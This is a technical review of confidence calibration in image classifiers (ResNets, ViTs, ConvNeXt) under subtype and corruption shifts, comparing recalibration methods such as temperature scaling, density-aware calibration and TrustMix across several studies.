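ImageNet-25 takes its seen subtypes from ImageNet-1K and its unseen ones from the rest of the full ImageNet collection. The number of seen subtypes per broad class ranges from one for "fungus" to 117 for "dog". Living-17 and Nonliving-26 come from *BREEDS* (2020), a benchmark that groups ImageNet-1K classes under broader ones. In both, each broad class has two seen and two unseen subtypes. Human annotators were more accurate with these groups than with groups taken directly from WordNet, the hierarchy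 of concepts behind ImageNet's class list. In iNaturalist, the broad classes are biological orders and the subtypes are species. CIFAR-100 served only as a low-resolution check.

On the first four collections, Su and colleagues compared AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the smallest standard ConvNeXt. ResNet-18 has about 12 million parameters and ViT-B/16 about 87 million. Every network started from random weights and learned only the broad labels. Training took 50 passes through ImageNet-25 and 90 through each of the next three collections. AlexNet and the ResNets used stochastic gradient descent, while the ViT and ConvNeXt used the AdamW optimiser because their training failed without it. Su and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on held-out images of seen subtypes.

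They measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins on test sets that give each broad class equal weight. Switching to bins with equal numbers of images changed the rise in ECE from seen to unseen subtypes by at most 0.007. The published numbers come from one training run per network, but a second run with different initial weights gave similar results.

### Results by architecture

All five networks became strongly overconfident on unseen subtypes. The table gives the results on ImageNet-25, first for seen subtypes and then for unseen ones.

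| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.7%, 51.3% | 82.8%, 72.7% | 0.021, 0.214 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.0%, 60.0% | 92.6%, 81.2% | 0.026, 0.212 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0%, 60.7% | 93.4%, 82.3% | 0.025, 0.217 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1%, 50.1% | 92.5%, 83.9% | 0.084, 0.338 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 91.3%, 61.3% | 95.4%, 86.7% | 0.041, 0.254 |

Accuracy fell by about 30 points or more, but confidence fell by only 9 to 11. The next table gives accuracy and ECE on the unseen subtypes of the other three collections.

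| Network | Living-17 | Nonliving-26 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.8%, 0.277 | 39.8%, 0.246 | 61.2%, 0.091 |
| ResNet-18 | 61.4%, 0.250 | 46.5%, 0.281 | 62.8%, 0.188 |
| ResNet-50 | 56.8%, 0.276 | 45.3%, 0.265 | 63.6%, 0.193 |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.5%, 0.395 | 30.3%, 0.458 | 56.2%, 0.290 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 57.3%, 0.298 | 42.9%, 0.337 | 69.6%, 0.199 |

More accurate architectures were not generally better calibrated in these tests. The ViT had the lowest accuracy and the highest ECE on all four collections, which fits the usual pattern. But ConvNeXt-T, the most accurate network on ImageNet-25 and iNaturalist, had the second-highest ECE on all four. AlexNet had the second-lowest accuracy on every collection but the lowest ECE on Nonliving-26 and iNaturalist.

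The ViT and ConvNeXt did poorly partly because their confidence fell less for each point of accuracy they lost. Across the collections, their drop in confidence was 22% to 35% of their drop in accuracy, compared with 27% to 44% for the three older networks. On every collection, both had a lower percentage than any of the older networks.

The newer architectures may not be the cause of this, because the two newer designs were also the two trained with AdamW. The ViT was also at a disadvantage, since ViTs do badly unless they have extensive pretraining or strong regularisation. It was already badly calibrated on the seen subtypes of Nonliving-26, with an ECE of 0.212.

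A second training method gives more direct evidence about the role of training. On the two BREEDS tasks, Su and colleagues also trained each network to name the seen subtypes individually, froze it and trained a new output layer for the broad classes. They describe the change in method as neutral because it altered the rise in ECE from seen to unseen subtypes by less than 0.06, but it removed most of the difference between the architectures. Across all five networks, the drop in confidence was 27% to 30% of the drop in accuracy on Living-17 and 37% to 42% on Nonliving-26.

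The ranking changed as well. With the original method, the ViT's rise in ECE on Nonliving-26 was 0.245, almost as large as ConvNeXt's 0.248. With the second method it was 0.191, the smallest of the five. Su and colleagues write that the ViT had the largest rise on all three ImageNet-based collections, but their own figures show a larger rise for ConvNeXt on Nonliving-26. They conclude that a more modern network is not the safer choice, which holds at most for networks trained from scratch on the broad labels.

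### Corruption that costs the same accuracy

The central experiment compares unseen subtypes with corrupted images that cause the same loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities to the test images of seen subtypes. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find the severity at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on unseen subtypes, and noted the fall in confidence there. They then averaged these falls over the corruptions that could be matched.

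| Collection | Corruptions matched | Fall in confidence, corrupted images | Fall in confidence, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 11 | 23.1 points | 16.2 points |
| iNaturalist | 3 | 8.3 points | 3.8 points |

On ImageNet-25, corruption and unseen subtypes each lowered accuracy by about 30 points. The network's overconfidence rose by about 12 points under corruption and about 19 points on unseen subtypes. The iNaturalist result is less certain, because most corruptions, even at their mildest severity, lowered accuracy more than the unseen species did.

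Su and colleagues conclude that the network reacts to visible damage but not to unfamiliar subtypes. This explanation is plausible for their ResNet-50, because an image of an unfamiliar breed is as sharp and well lit as the training images.

However, the difference almost vanished with a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, where only a new output layer was trained. On unseen subtypes, its confidence fell 52% as much as its accuracy, compared with 37% for the network trained from scratch. On corrupted images, these figures were 56% and 76% respectively. The 76% is higher than the roughly 61% implied by the main experiment, so the two calculations probably differ. Pretraining thus made confidence respond more to new subtypes but less to corruption. With pretraining, ECE rose by 0.128 from seen to unseen subtypes, which is still large but smaller than the rise of 0.192 without it.

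The pretrained network had learned to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the original had learned only 25 broad labels, so either the extra classes or the finer labels could explain the improvement. The second training method separated these explanations on the BREEDS tasks, where finer labels alone barely changed ResNet-50's rise in ECE. However, Su and colleagues did not try that method on ImageNet-25.

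### Which broad classes fail

There were large differences between classes that don't show in the averages. On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50's accuracy on "dog" fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%, and its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.022. For "big cat", which had three seen subtypes, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3% and ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.806. ImageNet-25 also has a "cat" class, which may account for many of these errors. *BREEDS* had earlier reported that the loss of accuracy varied widely between broad classes for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and another convolutional network, DenseNet-121.

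The more subtypes of a broad class a model had seen, the less overconfident it was on unseen ones, with a rank correlation of −0.82. To test whether the number of subtypes was the cause, Su and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with one to four subtypes per broad class while keeping the number of images fixed. ECE rose by 0.306 with one subtype and by 0.226 with four.

Accuracy on unseen subtypes rose from 26.1% to 45.8% in the same experiment, which seems to explain the whole improvement. If the network was overconfident throughout, as in all the main results, its confidence fell about 43% as much as its accuracy, whether it was trained with one subtype or four. More varied training images helped the network recognise new subtypes, but didn't make its confidence fall any further for a given loss of accuracy.

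### Standard remedies

Su and colleagues tried temperature scaling and vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier and constant for each class. They fitted both on held-out images of seen subtypes. The table gives ResNet-50's ECE on unseen subtypes.

| Collection | No adjustment | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 0.217 | 0.178 | 0.166 |
| Living-17 | 0.276 | 0.196 | 0.253 |
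| Nonliving-26 | 0.265 | 0.187 | 0.250 |
| iNaturalist | 0.193 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

Both methods lowered ECE on unseen subtypes, but neither brought it close to the level on seen subtypes. Across all five architectures, ECE after temperature scaling was still 0.033 to 0.194 higher on unseen subtypes. Fitting the temperature on the unseen subtypes lowered their ECE to between 0.02 and 0.05, but raised ECE on seen subtypes to about 0.10 by making the network underconfident there. A developer would therefore need to know which images show new subtypes before choosing the temperature.

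Standard tests for unfamiliar images were too weak to pick out unseen subtypes reliably. For ResNet-50, a confidence cut-off that flagged 5% of the seen-subtype images flagged only 12% to 16% of the unseen-subtype images on the three ImageNet-based collections and 6% on iNaturalist. The distance between an image's internal representation and those of the training classes did slightly worse than chance, but with the pretrained network on ImageNet-25, it ranked an unseen-subtype image as more unusual than a seen-subtype one in about 75% of pairs.

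Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a system that only sets aside its least confident predictions doesn't need calibration if confidence still ranks predictions well. But the ranking also got worse on unseen subtypes, with ResNet-50's AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors on ImageNet-25 falling from 0.93 to 0.78. Su and colleagues think temperature scaling cannot repair this loss. Changing the temperature can reorder images by confidence when there are more than two classes, but there is no reason to expect it to restore so much lost information.

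### Smaller comparisons

Other studies of ImageNet subsets are less informative about architecture. To compare ways of computing confidence, Jaeger and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on Entity-13, a BREEDS task with 157,120 training images and 167,592 test images of unseen subtypes. They trained the ResNet for 300 epochs but fine-tuned a pretrained ViT and gave it larger images, so a difference in ECE between the two networks could come from pretraining or image size.

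Roschewitz and colleagues included Living-17 and Entity-30 among their eight tasks, but they averaged ECE over the six architectures trained from scratch. Adding label smoothing and entropy regularisation halved this average under shift on both tasks. This effect is larger than any difference among the four convolutional networks that Su and colleagues tested on Living-17. Roschewitz and colleagues' results may overstate the advantage of fine-tuned foundation models on these tasks, because models such as CLIP were probably trained on web images of many of the "unseen" animals.

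*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) uses a subset of ImageNet's images rather than a subset of its classes. It compares a ResNet with a ViT on 1,000 validation images, with brightness varied from 50% below to 50% above normal. It uses two calibration measures that need no bins, because binning the probabilities of all 1,000 classes together would require far too many.

One measure, CKCE, depends on how often each class is correct given the predicted probabilities. The ViT scored better on it at every brightness, and the scores hardly changed. The other, JKCE, also depends on how often the network makes each kind of prediction, and which network scored better on it changed with brightness. The study treats CKCE's stability as a strength because it assumes that changing the brightness doesn't change what the probabilities mean. That assumption is doubtful for stronger shifts,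 which usually make predictions at a given confidence less accurate.

None of these studies tested an MLP-Mixer. The evidence on Mixers and class subsets comes from Minderer and colleagues, who tested four Mixers with 60 to 590 million parameters. These were among the better networks on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

### What matching accuracy adds

In a survey of different models, accuracy usually varies along with training and average confidence. Su and colleagues kept the network fixed and matched two shifts so that each lowered accuracy by the same amount. Confidence fell about seven points less on unseen subtypes than under the other shift, so lost accuracy alone does not determine calibration. A curve that predicts ECE from error on corrupted images can therefore fail on another kind of shift, as the separate curves that Minderer and colleagues fitted already suggested.

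Matching models by accuracy can also help to compare architectures. Vishniakov and colleagues deliberately chose a ConvNeXt and a ViT with equal ImageNet accuracy, so the difference in ECE between them on clean images cannot be due to accuracy.

In ImageNet-25, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are a similar pair under shift. They had nearly the same accuracy on seen subtypes (91.0% and 91.3%) and on unseen ones (60.7% and 61.3%), but ConvNeXt-T's ECE on unseen subtypes was 0.037 higher. With 7,500 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.006, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference in ECE. The cause could be the architecture or the optimiser. After temperature scaling, the two models' ECE rose by almost the same amount from seen to unseen subtypes (0.164 and 0.169), so much of the difference was probably in average confidence.

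Two networks or two shifts can give the same accuracy but different errors. New subtypes can make a network misclassify nearly all of a broad class, as with the big cats, while noise or blur may spread errors more evenly. Su and colleagues ran the corruption comparison only on ResNet-50. Repeating it with a ViT, a Mixer and a ConvNeXt after the same pretraining would show whether confidence falls more in some of these designs than in others for the same loss of accuracy.

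## Recalibration experiments and whether they change the ranking

Recalibrating each network on clean images removes most of the differences in ECE on those images. Under domain shift, the differences between architectures may shrink, persist or grow, depending largely on whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident before recalibration.

### One architecture, several ways of computing confidence

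Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, kept the architecture fixed for each dataset (ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 for ImageNet) and varied the method that produces the confidence. They tested on 16 corruptions at five severities, which gives 80 shifted test sets per dataset. The table shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the 80 ImageNet sets.

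| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Random weights, last layer only | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network. Here it stayed on during testing, and the final probabilities were the average of 128 predictions. The ensemble averaged the outputs of ten networks trained from different random weights, though an ensemble of five gave most of the benefit.

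Dropout had the lowest ECE at the lower quartile, but at the upper quartile its ECE was twice the ensemble's. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration and accuracy on clean images do not usually lead to better calibration under shift. An ensemble probably does well because its members disagree more on unfamiliar images, and averaging conflicting predictions lowers its confidence.

Temperature scaling still helped on ImageNet, where it lowered ECE by about 0.03 at all three quartiles. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the upper quartile from 0.288 to 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. It made calibration worse in a test on predicting ad clicks, raising the median ECE under shift from 0.097 to 0.113.

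The number of filters in the CIFAR-10 network was also doubled to check whether the ensemble did better just because it had more parameters. The wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. This fits the earlier evidence that larger networks are better calibrated under corruption mainly when they are also more accurate.

### Why architectures can behave differently from methods

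Minderer and colleagues found that the architectures that performed best on clean images tended to stay calibrated under shift. This is compatible with the results above because the two studies varied different things. The confidence gap under shift equals the gap on clean images plus the fall in accuracy, minus the fall in confidence.

Methods applied to the same architecture mostly lose similar amounts of accuracy under shift. If two of them are equally well calibrated on clean images, the difference in their calibration under shift comes mainly from how far their confidence falls, which a clean test set does not measure. Suppose both lose 20 points of accuracy, while the confidence of one falls by 10 points and the other by 18. The first becomes overconfident by 10 points and the second by only 2.

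Architectures differ much more in how much accuracy they lose under shift, and those that lose more usually become more overconfident. If the architectures that are better calibrated on clean images also lose less accuracy, ECE on clean and shifted images will be correlated across architectures. This correlation doesn't mean that improving a given network's calibration on clean images will protect its calibration under shift.

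### What a temperature fitted on clean images can correct

A temperature fitted on clean images can correct only the error that is already present on those images.

The next table shows three hypothetical networks that choose between two classes. Each is right on 82% of clean images and 60% of shifted ones. For simplicity, the difference between the two class scores is the same on every image in a set, and the shift reduces it by a third. Each cell gives the clean value, then the shifted value.

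| Network | Score difference | Confidence before scaling | Fitted temperature | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 3, 2 | 0.95, 0.88 | 2 | 0.82, 0.73 |
| Calibrated | 1.5, 1 | 0.82, 0.73 | 1 | 0.82, 0.73 |
| Underconfident | 0.75, 0.5 | 0.68, 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.82, 0.73 |

Before scaling, the networks are overconfident on the shifted images by 0.28, 0.13 and 0.02. After scaling, all three are overconfident by 0.13, so scaling improves the first network's calibration on these images and worsens the third's. Temperature scaling removes the error already present on clean images but leaves the error caused by the shift. To calibrate the first network on the shifted images, we would need a temperature of about 4.9, which we could find only with labelled images from the new domain.

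Both effects occur in real networks. As described earlier, temperature scaling worsened EVA's calibration under severe corruption and hardly changed the calibration of most satellite-image encoders under cloud.

### Density-aware calibration

A method that chooses a different temperature for each image can respond to a shift even if it learns only from clean images. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a method, density-aware calibration (DAC), which lowers confidence on images that the network represents differently from the training images.

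For a new image $x$, DAC takes the network's internal features at several layers and compares them with the features of stored training images at the same layers. At each layer $l$ it records $s_l$, the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image. On ImageNet, $k$ is 10 and the stored images are 1% of the training set. DAC then divides the class scores by

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l,$$

where the weights $w_l$ cannot be negative, so a greater distance never raises confidence. As with temperature scaling, the prediction stays the same. If a single layer had a weight of 2 and $w_0$ were 0.6, an image at distance 0.2 would get a temperature of 1.0 and one at distance 0.5 would get 1.6. With class scores of 2, 1 and 0, the confidence would be 0.67 for the first image and 0.55 for the second.

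Tomani and colleagues fitted the weights on held-out clean images by minimising the squared error of the probabilities. This can work because clean images also differ in how unusual they are. If the network is overconfident on the unusual ones, the fitted weights will lower confidence as distance grows. DAC then passes its adjusted scores to an ordinary recalibration method.

### A ViT against recalibrated convolutional networks

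Tomani and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks on clean images and on 18 corruptions at five severities. The table gives ECE averaged over the clean level and the five severities. Ensemble temperature scaling (ETS) blends temperature-scaled, original and uniform probabilities.

| Network | No adjustment | Temperature scaling | ETS | ETS with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
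| ResNet-152 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| BiT-M | 0.117 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.063 | 0.039 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | 0.154 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Xception | 0.305 | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.080 |

The unadjusted ViT was better calibrated than every convolutional network, even after those networks were recalibrated with any of the five standard methods in the comparison. Its ECE was 0.067 lower than that of the unadjusted ResNet-152. Temperature scaling cut this gap to about 0.002, and with ETS and DAC the two networks were level. Recalibration can therefore remove most of an architectural difference that looks large in raw ECE.

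The comparison with BiT-M is fairer to the convolutional design because BiT-M is a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21K, like the ViT. Recalibration narrowed this gap too, but the ViT stayed ahead by 0.030 after temperature scaling and by 0.006 with ETS and DAC.

Two networks with equal ECE are not necessarily equally useful. With ETS and DAC, the ViT and the ResNet-152 had the same ECE, but the ViT had a mean Brier score of 0.581 and the ResNet-152 had 0.633. ResNeXt-WSL had the best Brier score of the six, 0.507, despite its higher ECE, presumably because it was the most accurate. Recalibration changed Brier scores far less than it changed ECE.

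### A newer comparison in which temperature scaling backfires

In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) also compared a ResNet-152 with a ViT-B/16, using library versions trained on the ImageNet training images. They fitted each recalibration method on half of the 50,000 validation images and used the other half as the clean test set. For the shifted test set, they applied one randomly chosen corruption to each of those test images at the highest severity. The results are averages over three random splits.

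| Adjustment | ResNet-152, clean | ResNet-152, shifted | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| DAC | 0.036 | 0.132 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| Order-preserving network | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| TrustMix | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

The order-preserving network is a small network that transforms the scores without changing their order. Two other methods, not shown in the table, gave the same ranking under shift. The ViT was better calibrated than the ResNet on corrupted images in all seven versions.

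On clean images, recalibration almost eliminated the difference between the two architectures. On corrupted images, temperature scaling made both networks' calibration much worse and raised the ViT's advantage from 0.012 to 0.082. Ziomek and colleagues don't report signed confidence gaps, but both networks were almost certainly underconfident on clean images, like the third network in the hypothetical example. The ResNet started out more underconfident, which offset more of the calibration error caused by corruption. Temperature scaling removed that offset and revealed the ResNet's larger calibration error under shift.

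The ResNet-152 of Tomani and colleagues was probably overconfident at first, since temperature scaling more than halved its average ECE. The two groups saw opposite effects with the same architecture, most likely because their networks were trained differently. A developer therefore can't tell from the architecture alone whether temperature scaling will help under shift.

Ziomek and colleagues found that the ViT had the lower NLL on corrupted images with every recalibration method. Higher accuracy may explain this advantage, but they don't report accuracy for these networks.

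### How TrustMix works

TrustMix, like DAC, measures how unusual an image is, but it also specifies what the network should predict for very unusual images. It has four steps.

1. It measures the distance between the image's features and the average features of the training images, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. It averages this distance over several layers.
2. It turns the distance into a trust weight between 0 and 1. The weight can only fall as the distance grows, and it approaches 0 for extreme distances.
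3. It mixes the network's class scores with a fallback, which is the average score of each class over the training images. The trust weight sets the proportions.
4. It shrinks the mixed scores according to their estimated uncertainty and converts them to probabilities.

TrustMix learns only from clean held-out images. In one experiment, Ziomek and colleagues removed the most unusual of these images before fitting. This typically harmed results under shift much more than removing the same number at random, which supports the idea that TrustMix learns how quickly to reduce trust from the unusual clean images.

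They report that TrustMix had the lowest shifted ECE, or tied for it, with every dataset and architecture, but their ResNet-152 on ImageNet is an exception. Its shifted ECE was 0.040 with no adjustment and 0.069 with TrustMix. The unadjusted network was far worse calibrated on clean images, though, so TrustMix is still the better choice for someone who expects both clean and shifted images.

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the calibration of both convolutional base networks under shift, but it also reversed their ranking. A WideResNet had a lower shifted ECE than a VGG-16 before scaling (0.288 against 0.332) and a higher one afterwards (0.225 against 0.185). With only three training runs per network, the difference after scaling could be due to chance.

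### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

A simpler remedy is to fit the temperature on clean images and some unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, even for networks that grade mammograms or retinal scans. They found that about one texture image for every ten ordinary calibration images gave a good compromise between calibration on clean images and calibration on shifted ones.

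For networks trained from scratch, exposure to textures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, whichever training loss they had used. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a more elaborate method that sets a temperature for each image and was designed for use with texture images. Once Roschewitz and colleagues controlled for exposure to textures, they found no significant differences between recalibration methods. After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than the others, including the combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation that had worked best without it.

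The improvement often came with worse calibration on clean images, where ECE rose on several tasks. This may be because a network cannot classify a texture correctly, so a higher temperature fits these images better. In the hypothetical example, raising the first network's temperature from 2 to 3 would cut its overconfidence on shifted images from 0.13 to 0.06 but leave it underconfident by 0.09 on clean ones.

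Adding DAC gave mixed results on these natural shifts. It improved calibration considerably on mammograms, worsened it on tissue images with two of the methods, and made little difference on several other tasks. Tomani and colleagues found consistent gains from DAC, but they tested it on artificial corruptions, which may change a network's internal features more recognisably than a change of hospital does.

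Networks fine-tuned from foundation models also benefited from the texture images. Temperature scaling with textures gave them the best average of clean and shifted ECE on six of the eight tasks. Their advantage over networks trained from scratch persisted under shift, even when those networks had energy-based calibration with textures. The published averages combine several architectures, so they don't show whether a ViT kept an advantage over a ConvNeXt.

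Ensembles were an exception. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the outputs of three networks, exposure to textures often worsened calibration on both clean and shifted images. Averaging already lowers confidence where the networks disagree, so a higher temperature may lower it too far. Ordinary temperature scaling of each network before averaging gave the best calibration under shift, while scaling the averaged output was generally better on clean images. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated of all.

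### Using unlabelled images from the new domain

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, asked exactly when calibration carries over from one domain to another. They assume that the images change but that the probability of each class for a given image does not. Let $\pi(X)$ be the true probability that the network's prediction for image $X$ is correct. Confidence then has the same meaning in both domains if and only if

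$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\pi(X) \mid \hat{P}=p] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\pi(X) \mid \hat{P}=p]$$

for every confidence $p$. Suppose that half of the old images with a confidence of 0.8 are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct prediction, and half are hard, with a 70% chance. The network is calibrated at 0.8. If three quarters of the new images at that confidence are hard, its accuracy there falls to 75%. If the mixture stays the same, calibration survives, even if far more of the new images receive low confidence.

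Dong and colleagues turned this condition into an extra training loss that penalises differences between its two sides. The loss needs images from the new domain but not their labels. Because $\pi(X)$ is unknown, they estimate it with an additional output layer trained on the old domain. This is a weak point, since that layer may be wrong about the new images.

In the hardest digit test, networks trained on two sets of handwritten digits and then classified photographs of house numbers. The table gives ECE on the photographs, averaged over ten runs.

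| Network | No adjustment | Temperature scaling | Expectation consistency loss | Calibration with labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.368 | 0.005 |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.808 | 0.772 | 0.384 | 0.009 |

Temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error of the first two networks, while the new loss cut it by about half or more in all three without changing their ranking. The ranking depended on the domain shift. When one of the handwritten sets was the new domain, ResNet-20 had the lowest unadjusted ECE and LeNet-5 the highest.

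After recalibration with labels from the new domain, all three networks had an ECE of 0.01 or less, so the choice of architecture hardly mattered by this measure. But if DenseNet-40 was overconfident throughout before recalibration, it classified at most 19% of the photographs correctly, which is too few for good calibration to make it useful.

These values describe networks trained for the experiment and can't be used as estimates for released ImageNet models. Dong and colleagues also used ImageNet-Sketch and included a ViT among their architectures. However, their definition of an uncalibrated network as one trained with cross-entropy alone doesn't specify pretraining or augmentation, so a very high unadjusted ECE in this setting would be weak evidence about ViTs or ResNets in general.
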